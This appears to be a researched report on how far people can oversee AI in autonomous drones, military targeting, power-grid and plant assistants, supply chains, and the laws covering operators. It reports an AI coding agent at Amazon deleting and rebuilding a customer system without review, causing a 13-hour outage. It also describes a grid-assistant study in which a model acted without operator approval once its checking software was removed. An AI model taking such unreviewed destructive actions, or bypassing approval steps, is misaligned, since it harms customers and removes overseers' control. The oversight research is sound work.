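A Ukrainian test may have killed people this way two years earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) rests on an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that in 2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to a stretch of the front, where the drones switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

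The claim that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers deserves caution, because the drones sent back no video. According to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and observers inferred that the autonomous ones had killed them. There was heavy fighting in Chasiv Yar, so the soldiers could have died in some other way. The account comes from one man in the drone business, who was speaking at a press event about a test that did not involve his present company. Even if he is right, nobody knows what else the ten drones attacked, or whether they would have spared a soldier trying to surrender.

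Ukraine has tested self-targeting systems since then. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that tests in occupied Crimea had targeted fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends. Both his claim and the Ukrainian findings about the Russian drone come from a party to the war.

### What jamming justifies

A pilot steers an ordinary drone by radio, and an enemy can drown out the signal with noise on the same frequency. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so

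$$\frac{\text{jamming at the drone}}{\text{pilot's signal at the drone}} = \frac{P_{\text{jammer}}}{P_{\text{pilot}}} \times \left(\frac{d_{\text{pilot}}}{d_{\text{jammer}}}\right)^2$$

where $P$ is the power of each transmitter and $d$ its distance from the drone. Suppose the two transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer stands beside the target, and the pilot is 10.5 km behind the drone's destination. When the drone is 2 km from the target, the jamming is already about 18 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 500 metres it is 400 times as strong. Better antennas and changes of frequency help the pilot, but the link is always most fragile at the end of the flight, when the pilot most needs it.

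In the most common approach, the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and software follows it for the "last mile". According to Kramer, both sides already used AI this way in several drone models, and Meduza reports that machine vision is used on a large scale only for this final stage. The Ukrainian makers of such drones leave the choice of target to a pilot. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the 2024 experiment, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

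Jamming is therefore a strong reason to let software steer a drone over the last few hundred metres, but a weaker reason to let it pick the target. Letting software pick the target helps when the link fails before the pilot can see anything worth attacking. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, but a drone can navigate by recognising landmarks with its camera, which need not involve choosing a target. Some drones avoid radio altogether by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but they must stay connected to it.

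Armies also have reason to want full autonomy because drone pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot puts none at risk. Some experts quoted by Kramer even argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because a shell cannot see what it is about to hit. That comparison is fair if the drone replaces a shell, but less so if it replaces a pilot watching a video. The argument also assumes that designers have designed the drone to recognise when it should not strike, whereas the mode that Kokhanovskyy described attacked everything it saw.

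A person who chooses a target can still rely on bad information. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the school strike in Minab as an example of a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

### Strikes that nobody counts

None of these reports gives enough information to calculate an error rate. The White House said that US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war and called all of them legitimate, while journalists found destroyed civilian sites. If outsiders confirmed 13 mistakes, the known error rate would be 0.1%, but nobody independent has examined the other strikes. The ship incident doesn't give a rate either. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's AI service in its first five months, according to TechRadar,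 but no one has published how many of their questions fed into intelligence reports. One of CNN's sources said that the error was not an isolated case, but the number of other cases is unknown.

The reports also don't show what people would have done without the software. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have terrible accidents but may still be safer than human drivers. Researchers can test that claim for cars because they can count miles and crashes for both. For targeting, they have a few notorious errors, some made with AI and some without. The Belgrade bombing shows that planners without AI can make the same mistake as at Minab, but not how often they would make it when preparing 1,000 targets in a hurry. They might have made more mistakes per target and still killed fewer people, because they could not have prepared so many targets.

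The people who talk to reporters also have reasons to favour a particular explanation. A contractor would rather blame the data, and an officer who approved a strike might blame the contractor. Agreement between several unnamed officials is weaker evidence if they all work for the same command or read the same draft of an inquiry.

Armed forces could measure some of what is now guesswork. Independent investigators could randomly sample 300 of the 13,000 targets and establish what each site was on the day of the strike. If none was civilian, the $3/n$ rule would put the rate of such errors below about 1%, which could still mean up to 130 mistaken strikes. An army could also compare planning teams with and without Maven by giving them the same target files, with some outdated entries hidden among them, and counting how many of those entries each team sent forward.

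## AI in power plants, grids and supply chains in operation

Power companies say much more in public about AI that advises their staff, by predicting demand, ranking repairs or answering engineers' questions, than about AI that acts by itself. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that AI is nevertheless becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, and that people will have fewer chances to step in as it displaces staff. Adoption is uneven. In an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, 96% called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it, according to POWER.

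### From forecasts to control

The most cautious use is forecasting. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. A forecast doesn't operate machinery, but people act on it. If a utility expects demand of 20,000 megawatts and gets 21,000, it will run short unless it has 1,000 megawatts in reserve. Utility managers quoted in T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* want to know why an AI has flagged a possible defect before they send a crew.

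Optimisation software compares many possible plans and recommends one. Air Space Intelligence (2026), an American software company, announced in May that it would provide such software to National Grid, which supplies electricity and gas in New York and Massachusetts. The software is meant to help staff decide where to connect batteries and solar panels and how to prepare for storms. The announcement includes no results.

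Operator assistants find and explain information for the people running a plant. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and their controllers, has one in use at two gas plants.

In closed-loop control, the software acts on the process itself. Alibaba's inventory network for Tmall is the largest documented example in a supply chain. The Japanese equipment maker Yokogawa announced in March 2022 that a learned controller had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and reports that grid operators have started to use AI to isolate faults. Isolating a fault means opening the breakers around it, so the AI is controlling the grid only if it opens them itself rather than advising a person who does.

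Engineers usually train closed-loop AI controllers in simulation, which is one obstacle to using them. Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* that a robotic arm that works perfectly in simulation may misjudge its grip on a real factory floor.

### The assistant at two gas plants

A gas turbine's controller runs tens of thousands of small logical steps, called blocks, every few tens of milliseconds. Some combinations of readings make it shut the turbine down. An engineer who wants to know why has to trace the shutdown signal back from block to block, which can take hours and a senior engineer's expertise. One block that monitors a valve on the compressor, for example, uses this rule:

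$$\text{alarm} = (A \text{ or } D) \text{ and } (\text{not } B) \text{ and } C$$

$A$ means that the valve is not in the position the controller commanded, $D$ keeps the alarm on once it has started, and $B$ and $C$ are two other conditions.

*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) explains how GE Vernova, where both authors work, built an assistant for this tracing. The plants do not let their data leave the site, so the language model has to run on a single server there.

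The first design started from a 6,979-page PDF of the control logic that engineers routinely exchange. A model that reads images went through it page by page and listed the blocks, connections and formulas. Its output for single pages looked plausible, but over the whole document only 51% of the connections it listed were right, and it copied 36% of the formulas exactly. Processing the document took 3.1 hours on four powerful processors.

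About 65% of the pages contained no diagrams, and the model invented entries from them. Printed labels did not always match the controller's internal names, and the model could not follow a connection from one page to the next. It also sometimes left out a "not". In the rule above, an engineer would then look for a moment when $B$ was true, although the alarm requires it to be false. No later step checked the list, so its mistakes would have carried over into any explanations that relied on them.

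The team then asked the plant's controls specialists where the PDF came from. The program engineers use to write the control logic could export all the blocks and connections as a table, which loads in under ten seconds. The developers had not known about this table because engineers don't usually exchange it.

The second design used this table to build an exact map of the connections and let a language model search it as an agent, choosing which tools to use and when to stop. The model made from 0 to 31 searches per question, so it sometimes answered without looking anything up. Fu and Gabriel compared this design with the final one, in which ordinary software does the searching, on 40 questions asked three times each.

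| | Language model searches | Fixed software searches |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for correct answers | 85% | 94% |
| Typical time to answer | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Overlap between repeated searches | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The overlap between two runs is the number of items both found, divided by the number at least one found. If each run found 20 items and they had 15 in common, the overlap would be 15/25, or 0.6. An engineer who asked the agent the same question twice could therefore get noticeably different evidence each time.

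In the final design, an engineer still asks questions in plain English. Fixed rules recognise common phrases such as "what drives", and the language model sorts the remaining questions into eight types or rejects them as unsupported. Ordinary code then finds the named part and retrieves the logic connected to it. One block name occurs in more than 150 places, so the system prompts the engineer to choose when a name fits several parts. The language model explains what the code retrieved but cannot alter the diagram the engineer sees. The system can read data from the plant but cannot send it commands.

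This makes the language model's opacity much less of a problem, because an engineer can check its explanation against the diagram. The model could still misinterpret the question and use the code to trace what a signal affects instead of what causes it. The diagram would then be accurate but wouldn't answer the question. The code also stops after ten steps or 150 items, though it records when it has cut a search short.

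The control logic shows only what could have caused a shutdown. When Fu and Gabriel replayed a real shutdown from October 2025, the assistant identified a valve out of position as a possible cause. Archived readings confirmed this, showing that the valve had stayed near 97 when the controller's command dropped from 100 to 40.

They report only that incident, and they have no measurements of whether engineers find faults faster or plants run more reliably. The 94% also warrants caution because another language model graded the answers and all the questions concerned the area around one alarm.

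### Assistants for grid control rooms

Research on grid control rooms divides the work in a similar way. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant that works on a computer model of the Greek transmission network, fed with measurements from the grid. The language model can only request analyses, and separate software checks each request against four rules:

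- Only approved tools may run.
- The model may take only a limited number of steps.
- No action with outside effects may go ahead until an operator approves it.
- Every number the operator sees must come from a calculation, not from the model's own text.

The rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models, including runs with deliberately misleading requests and data. By the $3/n$ rule, this puts the violation rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions. When the researchers removed the checking software, the model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that required it. This is unsurprising, since they had removed the step that asks for approval, but it confirms that the model did not stop for approval on its own. Without the software, only 39.2% of the model's answers had numbers backed by calculations.

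The assistant can follow its rules and still give wrong advice. With its main language model, it completed 93.7% of its tasks, failing about one in 16. Its approval rule also depends on the operator noticing bad proposals, and the experiments on reviewers show how much people's ability to do this can vary.

The GE Vernova assistant has been used outside the laboratory, but the control-room assistants have mostly run on models of grids. Among the earlier assistants that Mylonas and colleagues compare, GridMind ran on standard test networks and X-GridAgent on a synthetic Texas grid. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, plans to test Amazon's AI tools in its control centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026)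 find a gap between benchmark tests and real operating requirements in power systems and three other fields.

### Orders that people can change

Retailers cannot have people check every automated order. Tmall's network sets more than a million stock levels. Reviewing a million of them at ten seconds each would take nearly 2,800 hours, so planners have to choose which levels to review and which to change.

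The best evidence on how well planners choose when to change a computer's forecast comes from older forecasting software. In a 2009 paper, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual demand. At three of the companies, planners' changes made the computer's forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes improved accuracy most, while small ones often reduced it. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

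A plausible reason is that planners make large changes when they have specific news, such as a lost customer, and small ones when they just feel the number is a little off. Too many upward changes suggest optimism about sales. A company could therefore let planners override an order freely but require them to record the information the software lacked.

Planning software without AI has also caused expensive mistakes. Nike began using a new demand-planning system from i2 Technologies in 2000, and ended up with too many of some shoes and too few of others. In February 2001 it told investors that the problems had cost it as much as $100 million in sales in a single quarter, and its share price fell by about a fifth. Nike blamed the software, while i2 said that Nike had customised it too heavily. Nike later went back to basing its near-term production more on actual orders and less on predictions.

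Shoe companies order from factories months before the shoes reach shops, so Nike had already ordered many of the wrong shoes before it could see the error in its sales figures. Even an excellent planner would have had trouble correcting those orders by then. The AI agents that did well in the simulated supply chains received their shipments within weeks.

### Why operators want more automation

Grid operators' strongest argument is speed. Wind and solar output can change quickly, and these sources usually lack the heavy spinning generators that steady a grid. When a power plant fails, the energy stored in the remaining generators' rotation slows the fall in the grid's frequency. The initial rate of change is

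$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the lost power and $S$ is the total capacity of the running generators. $H$ is how many seconds the generators could supply that much power from their stored energy.

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 40,000 megawatts of generators running and starts cutting customers off if the frequency falls to 49 Hz. It then loses 1,600 megawatts of generation. With an inertia constant of $H = 5$ seconds, the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz a second, so the grid has five seconds to respond. With $H = 2$ seconds, it has two.

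No operator can diagnose a fault in two seconds, but a relay or battery following a fixed rule can respond in time. The need for speed is therefore a reason to automate, but not necessarily with a system nobody understands.

The case for using AI is stronger for decisions that require comparing many possibilities. Hendrik Hamann, a scientist at the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory, told a conference in July 2026 that uncertain weather, supply and demand can produce billions of plausible scenarios, while operators evaluate only a handful. He said models trained on grid data could finish studies for connecting new data centres in minutes instead of months or years, according to POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. His own teams built the models. If they are accurate, engineers could use them to find dangerous scenarios quickly and then check those with slower physics-based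 calculations.

AI assistants are also attractive because they can save staff time. Plants with few senior engineers have the most to gain from an assistant that shortens hours of tracing.

Expected savings vary considerably by use. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

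RAND also ran thousands of simulations of a grid shared by several operators. As more of them used AI, the grid as a whole began to perform worse, because the operators without AI struggled to understand the unexpected actions of those with it. An operator may therefore have to cope with a neighbour's opaque AI system.

### Looking for an accident caused by a learned controller

As of early December 2026, no published inquiry appears to have blamed a learned controller for a power cut, a shortage or an industrial accident. Recent inquiries into blackouts describe older kinds of failure. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026) sorts 15 major blackouts into categories such as storm damage, equipment failure and unstable voltage, but has no category for AI. A learned controller's mistake could still count as a "protection or control system malfunction".

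In a typical example from Puerto Rico, a cable failed at a switchyard on 31 December 2024, and the protection system cleared the fault in 97 milliseconds. But loose and corroded ground connections then fed the relays false readings of zero volts for about two seconds. Zero volts on a live line looks like a short circuit, so the relays disconnected four healthy lines. This overloaded other lines, one of which sagged into vegetation six minutes after the first fault, according to The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Blackout Traced to Loose Wiring* (2026). The wire in that line had less than half the cross-section that the protection models assumed. The whole island lost power, and Puerto Rico's energy regulator closed its case on the blackout in November 2026.

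Engineers fully understood these simple relays, but the relays still made the blackout worse because an interlock can be no more reliable than its sensor. A learned controller might have discounted the readings because four lines were unlikely to fail at once, or it might have acted on them as the relays did.

In August 2026, wrong data from solar parks in Cyprus led an automatic system to cut off about 140 megawatts of demand. The electricity authority was still looking for the cause, according to *ΑΗΚ*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

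People now suspect AI when large systems fail. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage and a nationwide halt to US flight departures came within a day of each other. International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced the outage to a software defect introduced in July, and that investigators of the flight disruption had found "zero evidence of anything AI-related". Both findings were preliminary. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that a US cybersecurity official's team compared network outages in the week of the two failures with the previous 52 weeks, and that the official said they were up only "a little bit".

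The closest documented case involves a cloud service rather than physical infrastructure. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, an AI coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the agent chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon says the interruption affected only one service in one Chinese region, and blames an engineer's overly broad permissions, not AI.

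Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same. But its engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes. Neither the agent nor the engineer using it needed that approval, so the agent's bad choice took effect without review. Amazon has since made the review mandatory.

### What owners and vendors leave out

The lack of accidents attributed to learned controllers is only weak evidence that they are safe. Few are known to directly control a grid, and investigators can identify an AI's mistake only if somebody kept the right records. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI had read or done, or why. If an AI gave an operator bad advice, investigators might well record only the operator's error.

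Outsiders often do not know where utilities use AI. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general asked the state's utility regulator to review utilities' use of AI because the extent of that use was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In September, New York's regulator had ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The order covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Utility Dive's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026).

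Most detailed accounts come from companies that sell or own the systems. These companies have little reason to publish failures, and competitors and attackers could exploit some of the details. Inquiries can also rely on experts paid by the company involved. Puerto Rico's regulator adopted the findings of experts from a firm hired by LUMA, the company that runs the grid. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and the experts' report criticises LUMA's own inspections.

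Fu and Gabriel's account is more credible than a press release because it gives figures for two designs that failed. But both failed during development and harmed nobody. To judge such a system in use, outsiders would need to know how many recommendations it made, how many the staff rejected, and how many recommendations and rejections turned out to be wrong.

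## What the rules require of human operators

The reports that New York has ordered will show its regulator where utilities use AI, but not necessarily whether their staff could catch its mistakes. Most laws and official guidance on human operators require people to be able to stop or correct a system, and many also require them to know what it can do and when it is likely to fail. None of the main texts clearly requires an operator to know why an opaque system produced a particular output. A missile crew could therefore comply by knowing that their software sometimes misclassifies descending aircraft as missiles, even if they could not tell why it had done so with a particular aircraft.

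### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

The directive requires the armed services to train operators and commanders to understand how a weapon's autonomy works and where its limits lie, including when an enemy interferes with it. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status and how to switch functions on and off. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Those personnel could be engineers or testers, so the system may still be opaque to its operator.

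One requirement works much like an interlock. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must break it off or request further input from the operator. This works even if nobody understands how the weapon chose its target, as long as the weapon measures its position correctly.

Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. They look at test plans and results, training, the display and a legal review. Developers need a new approval if the algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. This requirement addresses distribution shift only if somebody notices the change. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

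Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects do not need this senior review, but the rules on testing and training still apply. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would affect Maven, whose users choose targets for conventional missiles.

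### The push for speed in 2026

The update to the directive was due by 3 September 2026, 90 days after President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Nearly two weeks after the deadline, Oliverio (2026) still cited the 2023 version in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

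NSPM-11 requires national security AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". An officer can do that without understanding the system. This may be enough for a supply planner who has a day to cancel a bad order, but it offers little protection once a missile is in the air. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations.

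The January strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, puts more weight on speed. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Hegseth lists testing and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks". The directive is policy rather than statute, but it has its own waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the tests it requires.

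Delay can leave soldiers fighting with worse tools than the enemy has, but shorter tests give less evidence of how often a system fails.

The targeting doctrine that the military revised in April states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them.

### Anthropic's two limits

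The January strategy also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to Defense One (2026). The military was already using Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to attack without a person involved, and that the law did not yet account for AI's ability to piece together data about people. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits such uses and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

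Talks broke down in February 2026. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

In June, NSPM-11 turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without government approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant waivers of up to a year. In September, three Democratic senators called the Pentagon's treatment of a leading AI company "harassment", according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military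 AI failures*.

The government has good reason to worry about a supplier switching off a tool during a battle. The rule on changes also protects test results, because a supplier cannot quietly replace the version the military tested. But neither side's position specifies what an operator must understand. Anthropic's limit would have kept a person involved in the decision to attack, but it would not have settled how well that person could judge the target.

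### Promises between governments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It states that people who use military AI or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand its capabilities and limitations, judge its use in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This covers planning software as well as weapons. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no outside body checks whether anyone has had the training.

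In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not mention the warning systems that inform that decision. If a leader ordered a launch because an opaque system had falsely reported an attack, the order would still fit the statement's wording. The two governments did not agree to inspections, and neither is likely to show the other its nuclear command software.

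American policy was briefly more specific. A framework issued with NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI, barred agencies from removing humans from the loop in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. A December 2024 defence law still makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such decisions.

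United Nations talks may eventually produce broader rules. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one can block a text.

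The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which its 2021 proposal defines as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would come closer than any rule now in force to outlawing opaque weapons, but it would depend on whether people understand a weapon's effects, not its internal reasoning. A neural network that attacks only warships might therefore be allowed in an empty stretch of sea but banned in a busy port.

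The existing law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including verifying targets. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo argues that users would breach this duty merely by giving targeting software old data when they could have set it to flag that data. An officer can comply by checking a recent photograph, without knowing how the software works.

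### Power, water and other infrastructure

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act has the most detailed list of what an overseer must be able to do. Companies must design "high-risk" AI so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The high-risk category includes safety components in electricity, gas, water and heating supply, but not a retailer's stock-ordering network. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

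These duties were to apply to power companies and other critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The EU AI Act is stricter about some other uses of AI than about critical infrastructure. It generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but has no such rule for power grids. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation, but not if the AI runs critical infrastructure. Although a second approval would often take too long in a grid emergency, the need for speed is a weaker reason to withhold an explanation afterwards.

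In December 2025, American and allied cybersecurity agencies published voluntary joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It advises owners to train staff to understand AI's risks and check its output, to preserve the skills needed to run a plant manually, and to have a way of operating without the AI. It also warns that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. GE Vernova's assistant at the two gas plants fits this advice because it can explain a shutdown but cannot send commands.

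### Who would notice a violation

| Text | What people must be able to do | Who checks | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | Understand the weapon's abilities and limits; switch functions on and off | Senior Pentagon officials, or the ordinary procurement process for exempt weapons | Results of realistic tests with trained operators |
| NSPM-11 | Monitor the system and correct it | Heads of agencies | Tests in which people notice a fault and stop it in time |
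| Political Declaration | Understand abilities and limits; resist automation bias | Each government checks itself | Training standards and exam results |
| US–China statement | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Each government checks itself | Command procedures, which both keep secret |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand limits, interpret output, override and stop | The company that supplies the AI, then national authorities | Design documents, operating logs and tests with users |
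| Joint infrastructure guidance | Check the AI's output and run the plant without it | The plant's owner | Drills with the AI switched off |

In most of these cases, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system also checks it. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers of AI for infrastructure assess their own products, but national authorities can demand their documents and impose fines. Users must keep logs for at least six months.

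The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects to see how well the Pentagon follows its principles for "responsible AI", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said that their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, which is necessary for detecting distribution shift. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

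The office responsible for the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the auditors they were unlikely to hire more staff during a reorganisation.

Investigators may lack even basic records. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without that information, nobody can establish whether the officers who approved the strikes understood the software's limits.

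Oliverio reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. A record that someone pressed an approval button does not show that they were able to judge the target. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or an AI supplier.

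Planting errors in exercises could provide the missing evidence here too. Two targeting units might each approve 95% of the software's recommendations, but one might reject 18 of 20 planted mistaken targets while the other rejects only four.

### Whether "appropriate" is precise enough

The United States told UN negotiators in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of human judgement suits every situation. A rule requiring a new photograph and a second opinion would leave a crew unable to defend itself against a missile ten seconds away, while a rule requiring only ten seconds of thought would let an officer plan next week's strike on a building carelessly. For a similar reason, the EU's Act requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context.

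A commander can call almost any arrangement appropriate, and an auditor has no standard to measure it against. Just Security recommends using the update to tighten the directive's definitions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would not cover defences that must react immediately. An auditor could check compliance from a log, which makes the rule easier to verify than a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment. But five seconds is less than the 20 that an Israeli officer reportedly spent on each target from the Lavender AI system, so a unit could obey the rule and still approve nearly everything. ARI also proposes that suppliers document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before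 winning a contract. This would probably help more, because changing what the operator will see is still fairly cheap at that stage.

A general rule can stay flexible if officials must set specific requirements for each system. Before approving a weapon, they could state how much time operators will have, what independent evidence they will see and what share of planted errors they must catch. The standard for an interceptor would differ from the one for planning software, but an auditor could check both. Officials could already do this in the Pentagon's senior reviews for the weapons those reviews cover. Supervised defences and software that does not count as a weapon would need a similar process.

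Such standards would be harder to set aside if Congress wrote them into law, because the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements set by statute. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval did not make them law.
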